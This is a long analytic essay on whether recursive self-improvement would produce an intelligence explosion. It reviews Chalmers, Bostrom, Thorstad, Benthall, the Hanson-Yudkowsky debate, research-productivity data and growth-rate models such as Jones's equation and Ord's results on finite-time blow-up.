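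Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that the success of his argument turned largely on it. (Awret does credit one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, with the suggestion that design ability may show diminishing returns.)

### Better designers and slower steps

The LessWrong user antigonus examined the thesis in November 2011, in the comments under lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*. Let f(x, y) be the time that a mind of level *x* needs to build a mind of level *y*. People who argue for an explosion usually point out that smarter minds are better designers, which means that f(x, y) decreases as *x* increases for any fixed target *y*. But an explosion requires f(x, x+1) to decrease as *x* increases, which is a different claim because the target level rises with the designer's.

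Two made-up series show the difference. In series A, each mind works four times as fast as the one before, and each new level takes twice as much work to reach. In series B, each mind works twice as fast as the one before, and each new level takes four times as much work.

| Step | f(x, x+1) in series A | f(x, x+1) in series B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 builds level 2 | 8 years | 1 year |
| Level 2 builds level 3 | 4 years | 2 years |
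| Level 3 builds level 4 | 2 years | 4 years |
| Level 4 builds level 5 | 1 year | 8 years |
| Level 5 builds level 6 | 6 months | 16 years |

Both series reach level 5 after 15 years. In series A, all the later steps together take less than one more year, while in series B the next step alone takes 16 years. The minds in series B are still getting better at design, since a level-1 mind would need 64 years to build a level-5 mind and a level-4 mind does it in 8.

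The commenter gave an example of the same thing, f(x, y) = e^(y² − x²). The time to build a mind one level above the designer is e^(2x + 1), which grows rapidly with *x*. The time to build a mind one level below is e^(1 − 2x), which shrinks just as rapidly. Turing's computer was much less intelligent than he was, so his case belongs in the second category and shows at most that smarter people are faster at building things less intelligent than themselves.

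Thorstad has two further objections to Chalmers's one example. It comes from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show whether such gains continue over dozens of generations. It also equates intelligence with design ability, although some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Together, these objections leave the example with very little force.

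The comment accused Bostrom of the same confusion in an early article. An AI with an IQ of 180 may be far better than any human at building one with an IQ of 190, but that doesn't mean it will do so faster than humans built the AI with an IQ of 180.

Neither series is evidence about AI, and the levels in the table are arbitrary. If each level meant a hundredfold gain in ability, series B would transform the world before it stalled. Chalmers conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

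Chalmers's argument also implies less about timing than readers tend to assume. The proportionality thesis concerns the size of each gain, and Chalmers gets "soon after" from a separate premise, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain. If every generation gained 10% and took a year, AI would become a hundred times as intelligent in 49 years, which fits Chalmers's "within decades". He can therefore be right even if the strong version of the belief, which expects an explosion within days or months, is wrong.

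### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put time into the argument explicitly. *Superintelligence* has a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Human engineers supply the effort at first, but the system supplies more and more of its own as it becomes more capable.

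If the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps at a modest rate. To get faster growth, Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance equals 1/*I*, so that it falls as intelligence rises. A smarter system then puts in more effort, and each unit of effort achieves more.

His figures follow from a few assumptions. Start the clock at I = 1, with the system contributing as much effort as its human developers. Their effort stays constant, and by itself would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. Then

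dI/dt = cI(1 + I), where c = (ln 2)/18 per month,

and the time needed to reach intelligence *I* is

t = 18 × log₂(2I / (1 + I)) months.

Putting I = 2 into the formula gives 7.5 months for the first doubling. Intelligence grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nobody takes the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. But even a thousandfold rise in a year and a half would be an explosion, so the argument depends largely on whether recalcitrance falls in this way.

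Bostrom based this view on history. He supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and advances in software, while the effort put into them stayed about constant. If the same effort keeps doubling capacity, each doubling adds more than the last, so recalcitrance must be falling.

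Thorstad rejects both parts of this claim. The effort was not constant, since economists estimate that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. More transistors are also not the same as more intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If these corrections are right, recalcitrance was rising, and Bostrom's own equation no longer gives even exponential growth. This is the most damaging point in Thorstad's paper because it removes the main evidence for the assumption behind the dramatic figures.

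### Can a mind improve its own predictions?

Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, had already modeled rising recalcitrance in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). He let both optimization power and recalcitrance increase linearly with intelligence. Their ratio then settles to a constant, so intelligence grows by the same amount each year. He thought rising recalcitrance was plausible because a system would find the easy improvements first and have to search longer for the rest.

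A post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, reaches a similar result from a different assumption. If the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, as the post suggests by analogy with computer chess, then intelligence after time T is about T log T, so it grows barely faster than linearly. The post concludes that Good was not entitled to say an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that conclusion is surely right.

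Benthall then tried to show that recalcitrance is high for one essential skill, prediction. He treated a mind as a device for Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (the probabilities it gives to various hypotheses before seeing any evidence) and updates them as data arrive. He considered four ways such a device might improve. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is by definition what it believes before it has learned anything. It can obtain better data, but only by interacting with the world. Benthall concluded that a program could not improve much by rewriting its own code.

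When Benthall announced the paper on LessWrong under the same title, one commenter objected that everybody already agrees self-improvement has to stop somewhere. Benthall needed to show that it stops near the human level, the commenter said, and his limits could lie far above it. Another commenter said that recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence over the range that matters, and that Benthall had given little reason to think it does. A slower rise would prevent exponential growth but not all acceleration. If recalcitrance rose with the square root of intelligence, for instance, intelligence would grow with the square of time.

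These replies succeed, and Benthall had already conceded much of their case. Although he subtitled the paper as a refutation of Bostrom, he twice says in it that his argument is not decisive. His conclusions apply best to an isolated program with fixed hardware and no new data, which is close to what early writers on seed AI had in mind. They apply less well to the systems of AI companies, which continually buy more chips and collect more data.

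### Thorstad's five doubts

Thorstad begins by defining the singularity hypothesis, which he argues against. According to this hypothesis, the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, bringing about a fundamental break in human history, after which machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people will control humanity's fate.

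The word "sustained" matters to Thorstad because fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model found that population would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. It is now about eight billion, and the projections Thorstad cites show it levelling off at around eleven billion. He also notes that a thousandfold increase is demanding. It takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years.

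Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt runaway growth. The first is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The second is that research becomes less productive over time. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and cites falling returns in research on drugs, crops and computer chips. Since the remaining problems are harder in themselves, an AI researcher would face diminishing returns as human researchers do.

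His third reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process can't speed up, the whole process can get at most ten times faster, however fast the rest runs. New chips also need mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The fourth reason is physics. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much power through them.

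The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, researchers have found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance. Exponential growth in intelligence would therefore require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

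This last argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every 400 points a player gains multiplies their expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a rating that rises linearly means odds that rise exponentially. Thorstad reasonably invites believers to suggest a better measure, but until somebody does, linear progress in chess ratings is weak evidence about whether intelligence is growing linearly.

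Thorstad's points about research productivity, bottlenecks and physics are sound reasons to expect a slowdown eventually. How much they matter depends on when it comes, and he does not estimate where any of his limits would fall. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel reviewed a range of proposed limits in 2012 and still defended the explosion. In a passage Thorstad quotes, they set their minimum target at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. By that standard, a limit defeats the hypothesis only if it takes effect before machines are a hundred times more intelligent than people. A bottleneck that capped AI research at ten times its present speed would rule out Bostrom's curve, but would still allow a decade's progress in a year.

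Thorstad is more convincing when he argues that the other side has offered little support for its view. Apart from the appeal to Moore's law, he finds five suggestions in Bostrom's chapter for why recalcitrance might stay low. Three are that engineers could improve the first software copy of a brain, train an AI on more text, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all three may well happen but sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence. The other two are that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, and that an AI might improve itself rapidly once its general reasoning is good enough. He thinks these merely restate the hope they are supposed to justify.

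If Thorstad is right, some transhumanists have reason to reconsider whether to have their brains preserved in the hope of being revived later in software. People can already pay for this, through freezing or other methods. Some methods might work better on a living person, but they would kill that person. Somebody who expects superhuman machines within a few years could think this worth the risk, but a longer wait makes it more likely that the preservation fails or the company goes out of business.

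### Answers to Thorstad

The best reply to Thorstad appears in the comments on *Summary*, an outline of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Thorstad had written on his blog that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of doubling will steadily slow, even if AI does all the research. A commenter correctly called this a mistake. In series A above, every level takes twice as much work as the one before, yet progress still accelerates because the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. The commenter noted that the published paper avoids the error. There Thorstad says only that falling productivity would put substantial downward pressure on growth, which is also true in series A.

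The same commenter thought that the strongest arguments for an explosion resemble economists' models of growth and don't rely on the concept of "intelligence". If AI makes research labour cheap fast enough, the world could have orders of magnitude more of it than humans supply, even if no single machine is orders of magnitude smarter than a person. Thorstad's definition doesn't cover this possibility. He sets such economic claims aside as weaker ones that "merit serious consideration".

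Another reader asked why the growth has to be sustained, when a few days might be enough for humans to lose control. Someone, apparently Thorstad, replied that a shorter burst would be like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader still disagreed, because the break could come when humans stop being the most intelligent agents on Earth, however fast machines improve afterwards. Both have a point, but the reader's is about the arrival of superhuman AI, which could happen without an intelligence explosion.

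### Is the claim extraordinary?

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, and this sets the standard that all the evidence has to meet. In a footnote he defines an "extraordinary" claim as an implausible one, with a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. So the first of his five reasons for finding the hypothesis improbable is that it is improbable to begin with. He could have good grounds for that low starting probability, so the argument isn't quite circular. But if the grounds are that ideas get harder to find and that growth hits bottlenecks, he has counted his other reasons twice. If they are that nothing has ever grown like this before, the argument depends on which past growth counts as similar.

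Believers compare runaway growth with existing trends. The commenter who corrected Thorstad's blog mentioned research suggesting that the world economy has grown faster than exponentially over the very long run, in which case further acceleration would continue the pattern. The forum post *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion* puts the odds of explosive growth at about 60%, because it follows if the trends now driving AI continue at anything like their current rates. People who reason like this think that predicting a slowdown, rather than continued acceleration, requires special evidence. In 2013, a sceptic describing the same deadlock on Econlib wrote that the debate "comes down to fallbacks". Yudkowsky's fallback was "This time it's different", and the sceptic's was "I'll believe it when I see it."

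The starting point also limits what Thorstad can conclude. A criticism that only undermines the arguments for an explosion moves a reader's confidence back towards where it was before those arguments, a point made in the 2011 comment that introduced f(x, x+1). Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom are mostly of this kind, so they should bring a reader who started at 1% back to 1%, and one who started at 40% back to 40%.

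He seems to have become slightly more cautious about this. The abstract of his 2022 draft called the hypothesis's growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". But the published text still says that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and its proponents' failure to meet their burden of proof doesn't show that it is false.

The principle works best against the strong version of the belief. A thousandfold rise in intelligence within 18 months has no close precedent in economic history or elsewhere, so a low starting probability is reasonable under any comparison, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom offers enough to overcome it. The principle works much less well against the middle version, in which AI research becomes self-sustaining and speeds up over years or decades. Calling that version extraordinary assumes an answer to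 the disputed question of whether AIs doing the research would improve faster than their problems get harder.

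## Evidence from evolution, economic history and past research

Nobody has yet seen machines do all of their own research, so both sides have looked for evidence in the past. Hanson and Yudkowsky did this most thoroughly, in a late 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" means a sudden explosion in a single AI's ability. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the debate has an iconic status among transhumanists, rather like that of the Scopes Trial.

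### Farming, industry and the computer mouse

Hanson thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that the world economy might then take only a week to a month to double. But he doubted that a single hand-written program would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

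Hanson based his forecast on four past speed-ups: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Growth was roughly steady between these transitions and much faster after each one. He extended the pattern and concluded that another transition was perhaps overdue.

Hanson also noted that although farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming, no single village or firm ended up with everything. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily, so competitors could copy whatever worked. He contrasted these transitions with the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals.

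Hanson tested his readers' intuitions with an imaginary company called UberTool, which planned to improve a set of tools by using them on one another, in secret, until it could take over the world. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

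Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop lacked its most important part, because better software didn't change the engineers' brains. He thought the same was true of all human progress, in which science builds on earlier science but the brain doing the work has stayed the same since before farming. An AI that could redesign its own way of thinking would remove that constant, and he saw no reason why growth should then continue along its old curves.

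Hanson and Yudkowsky came to argue about method. Hanson favoured the "outside view", which predicts an outcome from what happened in similar cases. Psychologists have found that this often works better than reasoning from the details. For example, people can better predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping by looking at when they finished last year. Yudkowsky accepted this example but thought the method failed when the underlying causes changed. Human engineers had produced Moore's law while thinking at human speed. He found it absurd to expect that engineers who thought a million times faster, and could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, would still take 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

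Hanson replied that people find it far too easy to invent new theories about distant things, and should rely on ideas that have already worked on familiar ones. This is good advice, but to make his own forecast he also had to assume, beyond any ideas from economics, that four events, two of them biological, belonged to one series. He acknowledged the risk, and gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

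### What brains cost evolution

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the human brain. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* reports that a flattened human cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper, a chimpanzee's one sheet and a rat's a postage stamp. A fourfold difference in size, along with some reorganisation, separates humans, who build nuclear reactors, from chimpanzees, who don't.

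*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report for MIRI, argues that if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down as brains improved. By Yudkowsky's dates, however, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took only 1.8 million to become *Homo sapiens*.

He admitted that those are only three names in the fossil record. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger along the way. He answered this second problem with a result from population genetics. A new mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of *N* it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and needs 768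 generations. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 23,000 generations. If the benefits of improvements to the brain had become tiny, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

Yudkowsky found another clue in the size of the human brain. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so as more efficient ways of thinking evolved, a smaller brain could have saved energy. Instead the brain grew. He compared this to people spending more on lighting after it becomes cheaper, and inferred that additional thinking was still worth the energy it used.

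The argument makes it hard to believe that increasing intelligence gets exponentially harder at every level, but it has limits. The formulas measure reproductive success, and a small gain in wit could have brought many more children if mates preferred the wittiest person available, a possibility Yudkowsky himself raised. Fossils also provide no evidence about levels above the human one. There is also a selection effect, because fossils can be studied only on planets where the evolution of intelligence did not stall.

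The sudden jump from chimpanzees to humans is even weaker evidence. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of his posts in the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that humans had pulled ahead through a chain of improvements, each making the next more useful. In another post, *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that the jump only "lightly suggests" a threshold beyond which intelligence becomes far more powerful. Hanson attributed much of the jump to language, which let people accumulate culture. According to Scientific American, people looked like us 200,000 years ago but started acting like us only about 50,000 years ago, a delay that anatomy alone does not easily explain.

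The best objection came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later took over the gradualist side of the argument. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so there may have been simple changes that would have helped enormously but were never made. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that forgot to have a sales department and could go from selling almost nothing to selling millions of units overnight once it opened one. AI companies are unlikely to overlook such an easy improvement because they are always looking for ways to make their systems more useful. Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when engineers are aiming for general ability, but he still expected a fast takeoff.

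### A nuclear pile made of thoughts

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky wanted to go beyond exchanging examples and find out the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself. He borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

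He described three possibilities:

- With *k* below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one, and life goes on much as before.
- With *k* slightly above 1 there is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- With *k* well above 1 and little delay between rounds, there is an explosion.

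The delay matters as much as *k*. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count took two minutes to double because the pile depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that are released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding delay is the generation time, which is much shorter for an AI that can improve by editing its software than for one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

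Yudkowsky then listed past cases, which gave conflicting evidence. Chess ratings show the poor returns to computing power that Thorstad later cited, but better software can achieve the same result with less computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law of growth covered all these cases, and that researchers should look for a causal model that fit them all.

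The report does not supply that model, and its estimate of *k* for AI is no more precise than "probably large". Yudkowsky presented the question as an open problem, though he expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to explode, because anything in between would need an improbably exact balance, which he had called the "soft takeoff keyhole" in 2008. A commenter on that post pointed out that in his own equation for compound growth, dy/dt = *my*, the rate *m* can have any value, and no threshold separates slow growth from fast. Another commenter asked how he could rule out a six-month takeoff when he declined to make quantitative predictions, and Yudkowsky answered that human timescales are a narrow range within what is possible. But people will build the early versions, using human factories and budgets, so AI will start within that range and could stay there for some time.

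### Research that gets harder

The best data on returns to research come from economists. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) divided the growth rate in various fields by the number of researchers, adjusted for their cost. Scannell and colleagues (2012) made a similar calculation for medicines in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*. They named the decline "Eroom's law", after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

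| Field | Measure of research productivity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Percentage growth in transistor density per researcher | Fell about 18-fold |
| New drugs, 1950–2010 | Approvals per billion dollars, adjusted for inflation | Halved about every 9 years, or about 80-fold in all |
| Crop yields, since about 1970 | Percentage growth in yields per researcher | Fell about 5% a year |
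| US economy, since the 1930s | Percentage growth in productivity per researcher | Halved about every 13 years |

Thorstad bases his claim that research gets harder on these figures, and few economists would dispute the general pattern. But chip density still doubled about every two years throughout the period, a total gain of about three million times, because the number of researchers the industry employed also grew exponentially.

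An AI industry could use its own output as an input. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, worked through this for brain emulations, which are human brains copied into software. Once a company could run a copied engineer for less than an engineer's wage, it could have as many experts as its computers could hold. Hanson objected that rivals could invest in research too, so the leader would not necessarily pull away. This is an argument against one company taking over, but the industry as a whole could still speed up.

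The chip data allow a rough test of Yudkowsky's simplest argument for acceleration, in which computers double in speed every 18 months and then do the research themselves. The next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe these numbers, and they ignore the rising difficulty of the research. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. With that correction, the doublings take 18 months, then about 10, then about 6, and the series ends after 42 months instead of 36. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity barely slows the explosion because it was spread over more than twenty doublings.

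The figures for the whole economy support the opposite conclusion. At 2% growth a year, income per person rises by about 29% in 13 years, while the research needed to keep growth going doubles. If the number of researchers rose only in step with income, it would increase by 29% when it needed to double, and growth would slow. So the same study supports either acceleration or a slowdown, depending on whether AI research is more like chip design or research in general. The chip calculation also assumes that faster chips are all a researcher needs, although new chips require factories that take years to build.

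### A curve that bent

An accelerating trend can fit the data for centuries and still fail. The 1960 population model that Thorstad mentions came from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who published it in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had found that estimates of world population over the past two thousand years fitted the formula

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

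where *t* is the year. This is a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper so quickly that it reaches infinity at a finite date. It appears when the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population itself, so that each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
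| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Population growth rates peaked in the 1960s, but fifteen years after the article appeared, the actual population was still higher than the formula had predicted. By 2020, the formula gave more than three times the actual figure.

The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop much like Good's. More people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. The loop broke at its last step, when richer, better-educated people chose to have fewer children. No physical limit stopped it, and the formula could not have predicted the change. Believers in an intelligence explosion can reply that a company with more money would run more AIs, which would restore the last step. That may be right, but the episode is a good reason to distrust hyperbolic extrapolations that don't consider which part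 of the loop might fail first.

### Who has been right since 2008

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". One side predicts slow AI progress by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, the other predicts fast progress by comparing it to the atomic bomb, and neither can win. Fisher and Severini (2025) see the dispute over whether AI will transform society as a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technology itself.

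This is a little too pessimistic, because past cases can at least refute sweeping claims. The economy shows that feedback can sustain exponential growth for centuries, and the population curve shows that accelerating feedback can also break down. Human evolution counts against the idea that each gain in intelligence must cost exponentially more than the last. But using a past case to predict how fast AI will improve requires showing that AI research shares the relevant causes, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky managed this.

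Their debate did contain smaller predictions, which are easier to check. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review from the time of GPT-4, judged that Hanson had done a little better on them overall.

Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a huge database of facts that programmers entered by hand under Douglas Lenat, who had earlier written the self-modifying program EURISKO. Yudkowsky thought almost all of the project was "bogus", while Hanson found it promising. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before brain emulations, which now look as distant as they did then. He has since taken credit for predicting that simple, general systems would work across many fields. The review found no clear statement of this prediction in the debate. However, Hanson expected AI to need many specialised parts, so the success of such systems would probably have surprised him more than Yudkowsky.

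Hanson was right about computing power. Yudkowsky had thought that a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's with the right program. The deep-learning era began when researchers ran fairly old methods on much more powerful hardware, and the field has needed increasing computing power ever since. Hanson was also right that designs would converge and improvements would spread. Almost everyone now uses the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text.

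Other points remain in dispute. According to the review, AIs do share what they learn fairly easily, as Hanson expected. Several commenters on the review disagreed because developers still train most new language models from scratch. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as proof that machines could do without human knowledge. But DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started from records of human games, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

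The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky's original picture is that Hanson was right about computing power. A project that needs warehouses full of chips can't easily grow unnoticed, and it has to compete with other buyers for those chips. This makes a sudden takeover by one obscure machine much less plausible than it seemed in 2008. Hanson's success is weaker evidence about whether the AI industry as a whole could enter a self-sustaining acceleration, because humans were still doing most of the research in the years the review covers.

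Christiano has offered a clearer test. He predicts that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, will complete a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His caution seems wise, given how badly most people predicted AI progress over the last 15 years. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls that hardly anyone foresaw what neural networks would do after 2012. Even with hindsight, he knows of no principle from which he should have predicted it.

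## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

In 2013 Yudkowsky could only guess how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. Economists have since made the question easier to study, mainly by no longer trying to measure intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Developers can, however, measure how much computing power they need to train a model to a given standard. Algorithmic efficiency, or *A*, doubles when they can reach the same standard with half the computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

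The question is then whether successive doublings of *A* get faster or slower. Believers and critics can use the same equation and disagree about the numbers that go into it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a few computer scientists, including Ray Solomonoff in 1985, had tried to model the feedback loop long before the economists.

### The feedback exponent

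The simplest model of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the growth rate of *A*. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *r*, the feedback exponent, sets how strongly current capability affects that rate. If *r* = 0, *A* rises by the same amount every year. If *r* = 1, *A* grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If *r* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time.

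Earlier models fit this scheme. Benthall's model has an *r* of 0, and Princeton CITP's logarithmic model grows only slightly faster. Bostrom's equation approaches *r* = 2 once the system does most of its own research, and the 1960 population curve also had an *r* of about 2.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

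| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 | Half | 17 hours | 2 years |

With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings occur within about 7.7 years. With r = 0.8, the doublings continue forever, but each takes longer than the last.

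The speed of a takeoff depends on how long the first doubling takes as well as on the exponent. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes nearly six years if the first doubling takes a year, and nearly six months if it takes a month. So someone can accept the middle version of the belief, that progress would accelerate, and still reject the strong version.

The early doublings are also weak evidence of which curve the world is following. The first three take 2.6 years with r = 1.2 and 3.5 years with r = 0.8, a difference that noisy data could easily hide.

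### From human researchers to AI researchers

To find out what *r* might be, economists start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in the economy as a whole:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 52%.
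- β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β = 0.4, then after *A* has doubled, the same percentage gain takes 32% more research output than before.

The model already includes Thorstad's diminishing research productivity, as β. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth gradually slows. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to a rising number of researchers.

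Now suppose that AI can do the whole job of a researcher. A company with a fixed stock of computing power, *C*, can run twice as many AI researchers when its software becomes twice as efficient, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and therefore

r = 1 + λ − β

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers add more than the rising difficulty takes away. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, *r* is 1.2, and with the values swapped it is 0.8. Whether progress accelerates or slows can therefore depend on a modest difference between two values that nobody knows well.

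The model avoids Chollet's objections to the concept of general intelligence because it has no term for intelligence. It formalizes Barak's argument that enough ordinary minds would speed up science. But the omission is also a limitation, because, as Ord points out, the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which a company gets more and more researchers of the same quality. He thinks this may be a lower bound, since AIs could also work on making their successors cleverer, but he notes that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. Believers who expect machines to far surpass human ability need a further argument that a very large number of human-level researchers would lead to such machines.

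### What it would take to reach infinity

Ord's paper, which he published in August 2026, is about the most explosive kinds of growth. Most earlier models used a simple power of *A*, and with a power, any growth faster than exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord showed that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Consider

dA/dt = A log A

which might hold if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. If *A* starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential but is never infinite. Kurzweil had preferred this equation for exactly that reason.

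His more important result is that the time between improvements can completely change the outcome. The equations above treat feedback as continuous, but an AI company improves its models in rounds, and each round takes a while. Under the continuous rule dA/dt = A², a system that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one year. If the system instead adds its own square once a year, it grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but every number in the series is finite, and the same is true of any other rule with a fixed time per round.

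Ord proved that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if *A* rises without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If successive rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and *A* reaches infinity within that year even if each round adds only 1. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their sum is infinite, and *A* can't reach infinity at a finite date however much each round adds.

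Generation times will almost certainly not shrink to zero. Ord says that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades and that improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. Rewriting the software around a model may take only seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

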